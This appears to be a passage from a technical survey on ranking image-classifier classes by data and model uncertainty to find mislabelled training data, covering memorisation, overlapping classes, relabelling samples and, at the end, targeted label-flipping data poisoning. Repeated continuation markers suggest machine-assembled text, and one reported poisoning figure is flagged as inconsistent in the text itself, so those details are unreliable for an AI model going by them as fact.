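None of these tests singled out particular classes. *Position* (2026), which argues that data and model uncertainty should be represented jointly, comes closer. Its experiment swapped between 0% and 50% of the cat and dog labels in CIFAR-10, which mainly raised data uncertainty and lowered accuracy. Images with higher data uncertainty also tended to have higher model uncertainty, but the link was about equally strong at every noise rate, including 0%, so the wrong labels did not cause it.

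### How the ratio R_rel measures the leak

Toure and Stephens measured the size of the effect on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with random label noise of 10% to 50%. Their ratio compares how much the two kinds of uncertainty rose:

R_rel = (percentage rise in model uncertainty) / (percentage rise in data uncertainty)

An R_rel of 0 means label noise left model uncertainty unchanged, and 1 means model and data uncertainty rose by the same percentage. Toure and Stephens regard anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. For the 100 donkeys, model uncertainty rose by just under 20% and data uncertainty by almost 890%, so R_rel is about 0.02.

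Real networks came close to this when Toure and Stephens trained them from scratch on the noisy labels. R_rel stayed below 0.05 at every noise rate on both datasets. They then froze the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new Bayesian last layer on CIFAR-10. This time R_rel ranged from 0.74 to 1.97, with the highest values at the lowest noise rate.

Toure and Stephens attribute the difference to whether the whole network took part in Bayesian training. This explanation fits the Fashion-MNIST network, where every layer was Bayesian. But their appendix describes the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch as having ordinary layers followed by a Bayesian last layer, so on that dataset the important difference may be that the earlier layers learned from the noisy labels. The frozen network also had a different and much larger architecture.

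The range of 0.74 to 1.97 applies only to a low-rank last layer, whose weights can vary in only a few directions. With an unrestricted Bayesian last layer on the same frozen network, R_rel for mutual information fell from 0.33 at 10% noise to 0.03 at 50%. With Monte Carlo dropout, it fell from 0.73 to 0.19.

Percentage increases can also exaggerate how much label noise adds to model uncertainty. In the low-rank case, 50% noise raised mutual information about tenfold, from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats. That is less than 3% of the roughly 1.7 nats of entropy that a perfectly fitted model would have at this noise rate, so most of the uncertainty from wrong labels would still be data uncertainty.

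De Jong and colleagues found a similar problem with pretraining. They fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet network on CIFAR-10. The copies' model uncertainty was very small, but its correlation with label noise was at least 0.90, compared with 0.31 for networks trained from scratch. All three copies started from the same weights, which probably limited how much they could disagree. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did much better, with a correlation of 0.015, though this comes from a single run at four noise rates.

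### When model uncertainty rises anyway

Saran and colleagues measured how much a class's probability varied between passes, which reflects model uncertainty. When they swapped 15% of the labels between two classes, this variation rose 16- to 64-fold for those classes, in every run and with all three methods. In theory, it should have barely changed. Swapping 30% or 50% of the labels raised it little further, so the size of the rise is a poor guide to the number of wrong labels.

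The starting values were tiny, so large multiples were easy to reach. The shape of the softmax probably contributes too. With two classes, a small random shift in the raw scores changes a probability p by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.001 when p is 0.999 and 0.16 when p is 0.8. If dropout shifts the scores equally in both cases, the predictions vary 160 times as much for the class with noisy labels. The ideal learner in the donkey example avoids this because it is surer of its raw scores when the labels are mixed.

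Memorisation could turn label errors entirely into model uncertainty. Suppose ten networks, like Nakkiran and Bansal's, classify about 30% of new dogs as cats. Suppose also that each network is fully confident, but they disagree about which dogs are cats. Each network's entropy is 0, so the data uncertainty is 0. If three of the ten classify a particular dog as a cat, the average prediction is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, and its entropy of 0.61 nats is all model uncertainty. If all ten agree on every dog, the data uncertainty and the model uncertainty are both 0.

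The user can't prevent this by telling a standard Bayesian classifier how noisy the labels are, because it has no setting for that. Kapoor and colleagues contrast it with regression, where a model predicts a number and the user can set a noise variance that determines how closely it follows the data. For classification, they propose a loss with an explicit noise setting, based on the Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of probabilities).

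They also show that data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each image, makes the classifier less confident about its training labels. Measured data uncertainty can differ between two networks trained on identical labels, so an auditor should compare classes only within one training set-up.

### Splitting one prediction's doubt among the classes

Toure and Stephens ran their label-noise test mainly to evaluate their way of dividing an example's model uncertainty among the classes:

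C_k = Var[p_k] / (2μ_k)

μ_k and Var[p_k] are the mean and variance of class k's probability over the passes. The formula comes from approximating the entropy curve around the average prediction. The curve bends more sharply at small probabilities, so the same variance counts for more in an unlikely class. Without the division by μ_k, a rare class would always appear to have little uncertainty, because the variance can't exceed μ_k × (1 − μ_k), which is small when μ_k is small.

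The sum of C_k over all classes is approximately the mutual information. For the unfamiliar photograph in the first section, one pass gave 0.9 for donkey and 0.1 for horse, and the other gave the reverse. The probabilities for both animals have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so C_k is 0.16 for donkey, 0.16 for horse and 0 for car. The total of 0.32 is a little below the exact mutual information of 0.37. Averaging p_k × ln(p_k/μ_k) over the passes splits the mutual information exactly and gives 0.18 for each animal.

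Class uncertainty averages over all the photographs grouped under one class, whereas C_k describes a single photograph, and C_k for horse can be high in a photograph of a donkey. Toure and Stephens average each class's share of the model uncertainty over all images of one true class, which combines the two ideas. In their example, 55% of the model uncertainty for healthy eyes falls on moderate diabetic eye disease. These averages could suggest which other class the true class is being mixed up with. But C_k leaves out data uncertainty, where most label errors should appear, so it can't replace the average probabilities for this purpose.

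### What an auditor should compute

For each class, the auditor should list the number of examples and their average expected entropy (data uncertainty), mutual information (model uncertainty) and predictive entropy. Expected entropy is the best of these for ranking the classes, because it rose with label noise in every test that measured it. It also needs fewer passes to estimate. When Wimmer and colleagues used five networks instead of ten on CIFAR-10, expected entropy stayed at 0.048, while mutual information fell from 0.071 to 0.059.

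| Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Wrong labels or overlap with another class |
| High | High | Too few examples, or wrong labels in a network whose model uncertainty also responds to them |
| Low | High | Too few examples, or wrong labels that the networks memorised differently |

The number of examples in each class helps to interpret the last two rows. If a class has thousands of examples and high model uncertainty, scarcity is an unlikely explanation and someone should inspect its labels. Also ranking the classes by predictive entropy, which includes both data and model uncertainty, helps to catch label errors whose effect has shifted from one to the other.

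Whether having fewer training images raises or lowers data uncertainty depends on how the model is trained. Wimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble had about 15 times as much data uncertainty when trained on 1% of the images as when trained on all of them. De Jong and colleagues, who trained for more epochs when they had fewer images, usually found lower data uncertainty with fewer images. Low model uncertainty doesn't prove that the model has seen enough examples. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that model uncertainty can vanish as networks grow.

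The auditor should train the network from scratch on the suspect data where possible, since the split was least reliable with pretrained networks. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that no definition of the two parts is universally accepted, and they have released 13 datasets with known true uncertainty for testing the estimates. Whichever definition the auditor uses, they need a score that uses the observed label, such as self-confidence, to choose which examples to check within a suspect class.

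## What else makes a class uncertain when its labels are right?

A classifier can be highly uncertain about a class even when every label in it is right, and auditing that class then wastes time and money. The usual causes are resemblance to another class, too few examples, varied content, overlapping definitions and poor images. Some of these can raise a class's average uncertainty as much as mislabelling 10% of its examples would.

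### Classes that look alike

If it's unclear from a photograph which class it shows, a well-fitted model will be uncertain about it, however careful the annotators were. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of European polecats and domestic ferrets, which most people can't tell apart. Even experts may struggle, because the two interbreed.

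Classes that look alike can also cause false alarms in tools that search for label errors. In ImageNet's training set, confident learning flagged 437 photographs labelled "green lizard" as probable chameleons and 435 labelled "chameleon" as probable green lizards. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the method can also flag a correctly labelled lizard that looks like a chameleon.

### Classes with few examples

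A rare class contributes little to the total loss, so a network can reduce the loss by getting the common classes right even if it misclassifies more of the rare one. Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2019) argue in *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* that this moves the boundary between two classes towards the rarer one. Many of the rarer class's examples then lie near the boundary, where predictions are uncertain. Using Monte Carlo dropout on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, they found higher uncertainty for the classes with fewer images.

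Saran and colleagues saw the same effect in bone marrow cells. They cut one of four cell types from 2,673 training cells to 587 and enlarged the other three. The reduced class became more uncertain relative to the others with all three of their methods, although its labels had not changed. Small class size may also explain the high uncertainty of the 20-pixel class in Indian Pines.

Methods that look for individual wrong labels also make mistakes on small classes. Huang, Bai and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Aware Learning Against Label Noise on Imbalanced Datasets*, 2022) made one CIFAR-10 class a tenth the size of another and gave half of the examples random labels. A common technique fits two bell curves to the losses and treats examples under the high-loss curve as mislabelled. It rejected most of the small class, because correctly labelled examples there had losses as high as mislabelled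 examples in the large class. Huang and colleagues got better results by fitting separate curves for each class.

Calibrating the model is another remedy. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a toy dataset where one class had 10% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. Before calibration, the ten least trusted examples all came from the small class. Afterwards, the list included examples from both classes.

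Judging each example against its own class works for finding single errors, but it can't correct the uncertainty score of a whole class, because subtracting the class's average from its examples would remove the number the auditor wants to compare between classes.

### Classes with varied content

Class size does not fully explain difficulty. Baltaci and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 50 times as many images as its smallest. Three classes with 323, 66 and 12 training images had similar test error rates. Across all 100 classes, the rank correlation with test error was 0.92 for class uncertainty and 0.82 for class size. The dataset had no planted label errors, so ranking its classes by uncertainty would mostly have identified difficult classes.

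Baltaci and colleagues combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with ten classes of digits from photographs of house numbers, using the same number of images per class to remove the effect of class size. The CIFAR-10 classes generally had higher uncertainty. Their images vary in more ways. Their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which images differ, is about 1.5 times that of the house numbers. The gap in test error between the two groups grew from about 9 percentage points with 1,000 images per class to about 20 with 50, so error seems to rise more for varied classes when data is scarce.

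Weighting classes by their uncertainty during training gave Baltaci and colleagues the best result in 16 of 20 comparisons. It could make results worse if a class is uncertain because its labels are wrong, since those labels would then get more weight.

Toure and Stephens object that Baltaci's and Khan's measures both mix data uncertainty with model uncertainty. The objection applies more to Baltaci's measure, which uses predictive entropy. Khan and colleagues measured how much predictions varied between dropout passes, which mainly reflects model uncertainty.

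### Categories whose definitions overlap

The largest group of suspected errors that confident learning found in ImageNet's training set was 645 images labelled "projectile" that it assigned to "missile". It also assigned 433 images labelled "missile" to "projectile". Correcting individual labels would not help much, because the words overlap in meaning and careful annotators could reasonably choose differently.

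"Laptop" and "notebook" have the same problem. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, on the training images of both classes. It classified 36% of the laptop images as "laptop" and 45% as "notebook". If annotators chose between such names at random, a perfectly fitted network would have an entropy of 0.69 nats on every image, the same as if someone had completely mixed the labels of two distinct classes.

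A class can have both a definition that overlaps with another's and images with wrong labels. ImageNet's "tiger cat" means a cat with a striped coat, which many people would call a tabby. OpenCLIP assigned 57% of the class's training images to "tabby" and 24% to "tiger", and Kisel and colleagues take most of the latter to be actual tigers. They identified 151 ImageNet classes with overlapping definitions or similar problems. OpenCLIP's accuracy on the validation images was 73% for these classes and 87% for the rest.

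How much uncertainty overlapping definitions cause also depends on the network. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), more accurate models use labelling biases to pick the expected name among equivalent classes. A strong network might therefore be fairly certain about laptops and notebooks while a weaker one trained on the same labels is not.

### Poor images and crowded ones

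Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel ImageNet's validation images of minks. The expert confirmed 68% of the labels and judged 30% of the images too unclear to decide, for example because the animal was far away. That leaves about one label in 50 plainly wrong. If a network divided its probability evenly between two species on the unclear images and was certain about the rest, the class's average uncertainty would be 0.3 × 0.69, or 0.21 nats, about what flipping 5% of the labels to one other class would cause. If it divided the probability evenly among four species, the average would be 0.42 nats, more than flipping 10% would cause.

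A sharp photograph can also cause uncertainty if it shows objects from several classes. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images. One picture labelled "computer mouse" contains objects from at least 11 other classes. A network that spread its probability evenly over 12 classes would have an entropy of 2.48 nats on this picture, even though the label is correct.

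### Can a difficulty score leave out the label errors?

In *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024) tried to separate the causes of difficulty. They used a pretrained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on each class. An image's difficulty score is the reconstruction error from the autoencoder for its labelled class, divided by the lowest error from any other class's autoencoder. A score above 1 means another class's autoencoder reconstructs the image better.

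They also trained the autoencoders on increasing numbers of images and extrapolated to an unlimited number. The part of the difficulty that disappears with unlimited images comes from having too few examples. The rest comes from overlap between classes and complicated boundaries, but also from wrong labels, which raise the score too.

Marks and colleagues estimate the noise rate with a second formula. For each image, they divide the error from its own label's autoencoder by the average error from the other classes' autoencoders, and call the average of these ratios χ₀. They call the same average χ_rand when they use the best-fitting autoencoder instead of the label's. Then

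noise rate ≈ (χ₀ − χ_rand) / (1 − χ_rand)

The reasoning is that a correct label usually corresponds to the best-fitting autoencoder, while a wrong label corresponds to one that fits no better than average and so has a ratio of about 1. If χ_rand is 0.70 and χ₀ is 0.73, the estimated noise rate is 0.03/0.30, or 10%.

A correctly labelled polecat that the ferret autoencoder reconstructs better also raises χ₀. Marks and colleagues say that their noise rate includes all classification uncertainty, so it can't be used to separate overlapping classes from mislabelled ones. The derivation also assumes that errors are rare and evenly spread over the classes. When they used the difficulty score to find individual wrong labels, it did better than confident learning on hard datasets with artificially flipped labels. It was weaker when labels were flipped to the class that a classifier rated most similar,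 and the results were almost the same for human annotators' mistakes.

### Two classes with the same average

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clear photographs of otters, and annotators labelled 100 of them as beavers. It also has 1,000 correctly labelled photographs of minks, but 470 of these are too dark to tell whether the animal is a mink or a polecat. The dataset has 470 equally dark photographs of polecats, so a well-fitted network gives mink and polecat a probability of 0.5 each on all 940 dark photographs.

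| | Otters | Minks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 0 |
| Images with an entropy of 0 | 0 | 530 |
| Other images | 1,000 with 0.33 nats each | 470 with 0.69 nats each |
| Class uncertainty (nats) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Splitting the uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty doesn't help tell the two classes apart, because all of it is data uncertainty in both. The spread of the entropies does differ, and an auditor can plot it without any extra computation. But real networks scatter their probabilities more than in this example, and if the wrong otter labels had all been on dark photographs, the otters' plot would have looked more like the minks'.

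### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct check is to have someone relabel a random sample of the images that the model assigns to the suspect class and count the disagreements with the recorded labels. The sample should include images recorded under other classes, since the mislabelled otters are in the "beaver" folder.

The table shows how well different sample sizes separate a noise rate of 10% from one of 1%.

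| Images relabelled | Suspect the labels if there are at least | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of a miss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 errors | 3.6% | 18% |
| 61 | 3 errors | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4 errors | 1.8% | 0.8% |

About 60 images per class are therefore enough if a 5% risk of each mistake is acceptable. Separating 5% from 1% takes about 180.

These figures assume that the new labels are always right. If every recorded label is correct but the relabeller is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 61 has a 59% chance of containing three or more disagreements. Relabellers also interpret classes differently. Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of ImageNet's validation images had been checked by more than one earlier study, and that the studies disagreed on about two in five of those images.

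Expert labels are worth the extra cost when classes are similar. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels for fine distinctions. A language model can help by giving a second opinion. When GPT-4o disagreed with Volkov and colleagues' trained annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. If class definitions overlap, as with "laptop" and "notebook", even an expert can't choose the right label until someone rewrites or merges the classes.

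### Comparing the model with trusted labels

Some datasets include a trusted subset, such as a validation set labelled by experts, where the auditor can check whether the network's probabilities match the true classes. For example, the network might give each of 29 trusted images a probability of 0.9 for otter and 0.1 for beaver. If the 0.1 came from real resemblance, about one in ten such images would be a beaver, and the chance of seeing no beaver among the 29 would be below 5%. If all 29 are otters, the network is less certain than the images justify, which points to its training labels.

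The fall in a class's uncertainty after calibration could measure how much of that uncertainty came from wrong labels. Chibane and colleagues calibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities on a held-out set, which has clean labels in their main experiments, until the probabilities match how often each class is correct. For the otters, this would raise the probability from 0.9 to about 1 and lower the class uncertainty to about 0. For the minks, the probabilities already match, so the class uncertainty would stay at 0.33. They used calibration to find single errors, so their results don't show how well this works for whole classes.

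This check takes little work if the trusted subset already exists, but it can fail in small classes. Chibane and colleagues point out that networks tend to be underconfident about small classes even when the labels are right, which looks the same as the otters' case. The trusted images must also resemble the training images. In ImageNet, the validation images labelled "canoe" all show kayaks, whereas the training images with that label mostly show canoes.

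*Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (2026), a paper on automatic emergency braking in cars, uses a similar idea for single examples. It tracks how difficult a set of noisy probe examples is for the model and uses this to set the threshold between wrong labels and merely borderline events. An auditor could use this method when inspecting a class, but it doesn't explain the class's average uncertainty.

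### Adding data to the class

If a class is uncertain only because it has too few examples, adding more should lower its uncertainty. In the earlier donkey calculation, using ten times as many photographs cut data uncertainty to a fifth of its previous value when the labels were right, but hardly changed it when 20% of the labels were wrong.

Collecting and labelling new data costs money. A cheaper test is to remove half of the class and retrain the network. If the class's uncertainty hardly changes, it probably had enough images. Copying existing images can't replace collecting new ones, because the copies contain no new information.

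Adding data doesn't distinguish wrong labels from overlap between classes, since both persist at any class size. The result can also be misleading if the same annotators label the new images and make the same mistakes, or if the new images come from an easier source.

### Looking at the pattern of confusion

When two classes really look alike, the model confuses each with the other. If the labels are correct and the model is well fitted, the probabilities for "polecat" over all minks sum to the same total as the probabilities for "mink" over all polecats. In the example, both sums are 470 × 0.5 = 235. By contrast, the probabilities for "beaver" over the otters sum to 100, while the probabilities for "otter" over the beavers sum to 0. Confusion that is mostly in one direction is therefore a sign of wrong labels.

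This comparison requires the true classes. If the auditor groups the images by observed label instead, a well-fitted model gives equal sums whatever the cause. The images labelled "otter" give 900 × 0.1 = 90, and the mislabelled otters in the "beaver" folder give 100 × 0.9 = 90. Grouping by predicted class can make real resemblance look one-sided. If four in five of the dark photographs showed minks, the model would predict "mink" for all of them, and the polecats would appear to cause no confusion.

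The check also fails when annotators swap labels equally often in both directions, because the confusion then looks the same as when two classes resemble each other. Overlapping definitions can cause the opposite mistake. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* points out that an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", while a tusker may be a boar. If annotators label some of these elephants "tusker", the confusion runs one way although the labels are defensible. Reading both definitions takes a few minutes and would reveal the overlap.

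## Which label errors leave the class average almost unchanged?

Missing a class with wrong labels can do more harm than a false alarm, which takes up some of the auditor's time. The auditor never opens a class whose uncertainty looks normal, so its wrong labels stay in the dataset. A class with wrong labels can look normal when the network has memorised the errors, when there are too few of them to move the average, or when they follow a rule that the network can learn.

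### Wrong labels that the network has memorised

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that deep networks can memorise noise but tend to learn simple patterns first. The same order appears in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), where a network's accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, measured against the wrong labels, first fell and then rose to 100%. Early on, the network learns what donkeys look like, so its prediction for a donkey labelled "horse" doesn't match the label. Later it fits the individual photographs, including their wrong labels.

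Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, describe the two end states mathematically. A network that fits the whole population outputs the frequencies of the observed labels, as the entropy calculations assume. A network that fits each training example separately gives every observed label a probability of 1, so its entropy is 0 whatever the noise rate. The proof uses a simplified dataset that contains every possible input exactly once, so real networks only approach the second state. In their experiments, correcting the loss with the exact transition matrix did not prevent this overfitting. Accuracy still peaked early and then fell to that of an uncorrected network.

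Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how completely this can hide errors. They trained ImageNet-pretrained image networks on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels and saved copies during training. The table shows how often one network's predictions on its own training images disagreed with the observed labels.

| Source of the wrong labels | True noise rate | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs |
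|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Symmetric flipping | 20.3% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| Human annotators, noisiest set | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Symmetric flipping | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two epochs, the disagreement is close to the true noise rate. After 40, a dataset with 39% wrong labels looks almost clean. Li and colleagues did not calculate entropy, but they point out that a fitted wrong label has a small loss. This means the network gives one class a probability near 1, so the entropy is near 0. An auditor can spot the problem by checking the network's accuracy on its training labels. If it is close to 100%, the uncertainty on the training images is little help in finding wrong labels.

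Memorisation can also be partial. In Scott and colleagues' federated networks, a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image with a flipped label had a higher loss than a correctly labelled one 93% of the time at the lightest corruption, but only 70% at the heaviest. Scott and colleagues think the network gave the wrong labels more probability as their number grew.

Some networks become less confident when trained on wrong labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on clean data had an average confidence 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy. With 10% symmetric noise, average confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. It was 7.2 points below when 20% of the labels were flipped between easily confused classes. Each noisy result comes from a single run.

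Part of the effect may come from calibration. The training program fitted temperatures on a held-back slice of the same corrupted data. These numbers divide the raw scores to make the probabilities more or less extreme. A network that has memorised its training labels will often be wrong about the labels in that slice, so the fitting lowers its confidence. That could restore some of the lost uncertainty, but a single temperature for all classes would also add uncertainty to the correctly labelled ones.

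### What early stopping and held-out predictions repair

A network stopped early in training has not yet fitted the label errors. Li and colleagues show that it can already provide useful information about whole classes. They relabelled CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of them wrong, and estimated the noise rate of each of the 100 classes after two epochs. The estimates had a correlation with the true rates of 0.93 for one type of network and 0.84 for another. Their method compares the weight changes that training on an example's label would produce with those typical of each class. Because the method uses the observed labels, these results don't show that a plain average of entropy would work as well.

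However, a network at this stage is still bad at the difficult classes. When all the CIFAR-100 labels were correct, the network's predictions differed from 8.8% of them after two epochs. On CIFAR-10H, with one randomly chosen annotator's label per image, the predictions differed from 27% of the labels when only 5.2% were wrong. Stopping training too early therefore misses fewer errors but flags more correct labels, and without clean labels there is no sure way to choose when to stop.

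Held-out predictions address memorisation more directly. Li and colleagues trained four networks for 10 epochs, each on three quarters of the data, and compared their predictions with the labels on the remaining quarter. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate was 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points higher than the label noise rate. But the held-out images have to resemble the training images. When the team added visual noise to the held-out images, the gap grew to 13 to 19 points, although the training labels had not changed. Cross-validation on a random split avoids this mismatch.

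These figures count wrong choices, but class uncertainty depends on how spread out the predicted probabilities are. A network that has fitted every training label, like Nakkiran and Bansal's, may still make its held-out choices with full confidence. Li and colleagues' four networks trained for a quarter as long as the fully fitted ones, so their results don't show what happens to held-out predictions after complete memorisation. It is safer to combine held-out predictions with a modest number of epochs and several networks, because disagreements between the networks would at least show up in predictive entropy.

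Dropout seems to slow memorisation. Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, compared ordinary networks with networks that had dropout in every layer, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 35% wrong labels, and animal photographs with natural label errors. The dropout networks were more accurate on validation images in all three cases. They also had more units that rarely responded (51% against 9% in one layer of the digit network), which Goel and Chen think leaves less room to fit noise. But on the digits, both networks reached similar accuracy on the noisy training labels after 100 epochs, so dropout alone may not be enough to prevent memorisation. Goel and Chen did not average uncertainty by class.

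Another option is to limit how much the network can fit. Feng and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it to get close to the ideal state. Label noise can leak into model uncertainty in such a network, so the auditor should rank classes by total predictive entropy.

Collecting several labels per image would also help. If eight annotators call a photograph a donkey and two call it a horse, even a network that memorises the photograph minimises its loss by giving "donkey" a probability of 0.8. But a dataset with ten labels per image hardly needs a network to find its doubtful classes, because the annotators' disagreements already show them.

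Entropy depends only on the output of a network's final layer, which may be the worst place to look for label errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) argues that the last layers overfit most, while features from the middle of the network stay informative. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After 40 epochs, their method ranked a wrong label above a right one 96% of the time when it used the last four blocks of the network, but only 65% when it used the final classification layer alone.

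### Errors too rare to move the average

A few label errors barely raise a class's average uncertainty, even with a perfectly fitted network. Pair flipping at a noise rate of 1% adds only about 0.06 nats to a clear class. With the original labels, the ten classes that Alcolea and Resano later mixed ranged from 0.00 to 0.53 nats, so a difference of 0.06 between two classes doesn't indicate mislabelling.

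Suppose the average uncertainty in a dataset is 0.2 nats and an auditor inspects every class above twice that, or 0.4 nats. A class of clear images would need a noise rate of nearly 14% to reach that threshold. In a class of 5,000 images, almost 700 could be mislabelled without triggering an inspection.

A larger class doesn't help, because mislabelling 1% of the images raises the class average by the same 0.06 nats whether the class has 1,000 images or 100,000. The average is more precise in the larger class, but that class has 1,000 wrong labels.

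Looking for a partner class is no easier, because mislabelling 1% of the examples adds only about 0.01 to that class's average probability, and resemblance between the classes can add more than that without any label errors.

### A class with every label wrong

Suppose someone accidentally swaps the names "otter" and "beaver" in the file that matches class numbers to names. With 1,000 images of each animal, all 2,000 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 100%. Because the swap is consistent, the network learns it and is certain about every clear image. The class uncertainty is 0 nats, the same as with perfect labels.

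More careful training can't fix this. Feng and colleagues prove that noisy labels always carry less information than correct ones unless the transition matrix is a permutation, meaning it only renames the classes. A renamed dataset is missing only the correct match between names and classes, so held-out predictions, early stopping and ensembles would all give the same confident answers.

One-way mislabelling is easier to notice. If every otter is labelled "beaver" and the beavers keep their own label, the network treats the two animals as one class and is again certain. The auditor can't calculate an average for "otter", but the empty class is an obvious warning. If a handful of otters kept the right label, the class would be tiny and probably uncertain, and the auditor might blame the uncertainty on its size.

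Finding a renamed class requires information from outside the dataset. A person who opens ten images in each folder will notice it at once, and a model such as OpenCLIP might too. Every class is worth checking this way, including those with low uncertainty, because near-complete mislabelling does occur, as with the kayaks labelled "canoe" in ImageNet's validation set.

### When most of the labels in a pair are wrong

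A network trained on two mixed-up classes is most uncertain when half of their labels are wrong, and further errors lower its uncertainty. If 20% of the otters are labelled "beaver" and 20% of the beavers are labelled "otter", the entropy is 0.50 nats for every clear image. It is also 0.50 nats when 80% of each class is mislabelled, because the network gives the two names the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but swapped. Noise rates of 5% and 95% both give 0.20 nats.

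When 80% of the labels are wrong, the class average is high enough for an auditor to notice, but the repair can make the labels worse. Replacing each label with the network's prediction corrects all the errors at 20%, whereas at 80% it turns the remaining 200 correct labels in each class of 1,000 into wrong ones. A network retrained on the result would be certain about both classes, and the auditor could take the fall from 0.50 to 0 nats as proof that the repair had worked. Relabelling ten images by hand before making any changes would nearly always show whether most of the labels are wrong.

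Much of the theory of noisy labels assumes this case does not occur. Feng and colleagues, for example, assume that the correct label is always more common than any single wrong one, which is reasonable when errors are scattered. With symmetric flipping over ten classes, the assumption holds and uncertainty keeps rising until the noise rate reaches 90%. With pair flipping, this is true only up to 50%, and a group of images within a class can exceed that rate even when the class as a whole is far below it.

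### Errors tied to a recognisable subgroup

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 airplanes, 200 of them seaplanes, and an annotator has labelled every seaplane a ship, giving airplanes a noise rate of 4%. If the annotator had mislabelled 200 random airplanes instead, a perfectly fitted network would have an average entropy of 0.17 nats for the class. But seaplanes are recognisable, so the network learns to label airplanes with floats as ships, and its entropy is zero on all 5,000 images.

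The class average stays low even if the rule has exceptions. If 180 of the 200 seaplanes have the label "ship", the network has an entropy of 0.33 nats on each seaplane and 0 on the other images, so the class average is 0.013 nats. If the same 180 errors were spread at random, the average would be 0.16 nats, about twelve times as high. Concentrating a fixed number of errors in a recognisable group generally lowers the average because the network is uncertain about fewer images.

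Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* and found that networks memorise them rapidly early in training. Early stopping therefore fails, because it relies on networks fitting wrong labels last. They also observed that the network's internal features captured high-level meaning better after long training, contrary to the usual advice to stop early. Their project page, *Subclass-dominant label noise (SDN) in real-world datasets*, defines the problem as mislabelled examples dominating at least one subclass and describes it as occurring in real data.

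Held-out predictions don't help either, because the held-out seaplanes look like those in the training set and the network classifies them as ships too. Splitting the class into clusters and averaging the uncertainty within each one would also fail, because the network's uncertainty is the same for the seaplane cluster as for the rest.

Related categories cause a milder form of the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 species of plants and animals with 40% wrong labels. Their method recovered 97% of the errors when the wrong label was a random species, but only 49% when it was a fixed related species. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, it recovered 54% of the errors between unrelated groups and 28% of those within a group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. Their method is much more sensitive to single errors than a class average, but it still missed most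 of the mistakes that people are likely to make.

An auditor could find the seaplanes by sampling the "ship" folder. If the folder also holds 5,000 real ships, a random sample of 60 images has about a 90% chance of including at least one seaplane, which would be enough to suggest what to search for. But an auditor guided by class uncertainty would have no reason to sample that folder.

### Labels that an attacker has changed

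Someone who changes labels on purpose, an attack known as data poisoning, can put all the errors where they do the most damage. These targeted changes are harder to detect from ordinary accuracy than random flips, which tend to lower it. In Khan and Abusaqer's (2026) *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits by 7 percentage points, although a random forest lost less than 1.

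*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) uses a dataset of about 9,600 traffic sound recordings in six classes. Cars make up 84% of the recordings and trucks under 3%. Dahme relabelled 48 training recordings of trucks as cars, or 0.5% of the data, and trained a small network on the altered data. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, but the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the clean test set as cars.

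The 48 flips changed 0.5% of the training labels but 26% of the truck labels, since the training set had only about 182 trucks. Dahme also shows that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such errors, because even if the network misclassifies every truck, accuracy can fall by no more than the trucks' share of the data. Accuracy did not fall at all, which is a little odd. It suggests that the original network already got many trucks wrong or that the new one did better on some other class. The test with 2% of the data reportedly flipped 192 trucks, which is more than the training set contained. The experiment used one small network, so the exact success rates deserve some caution.

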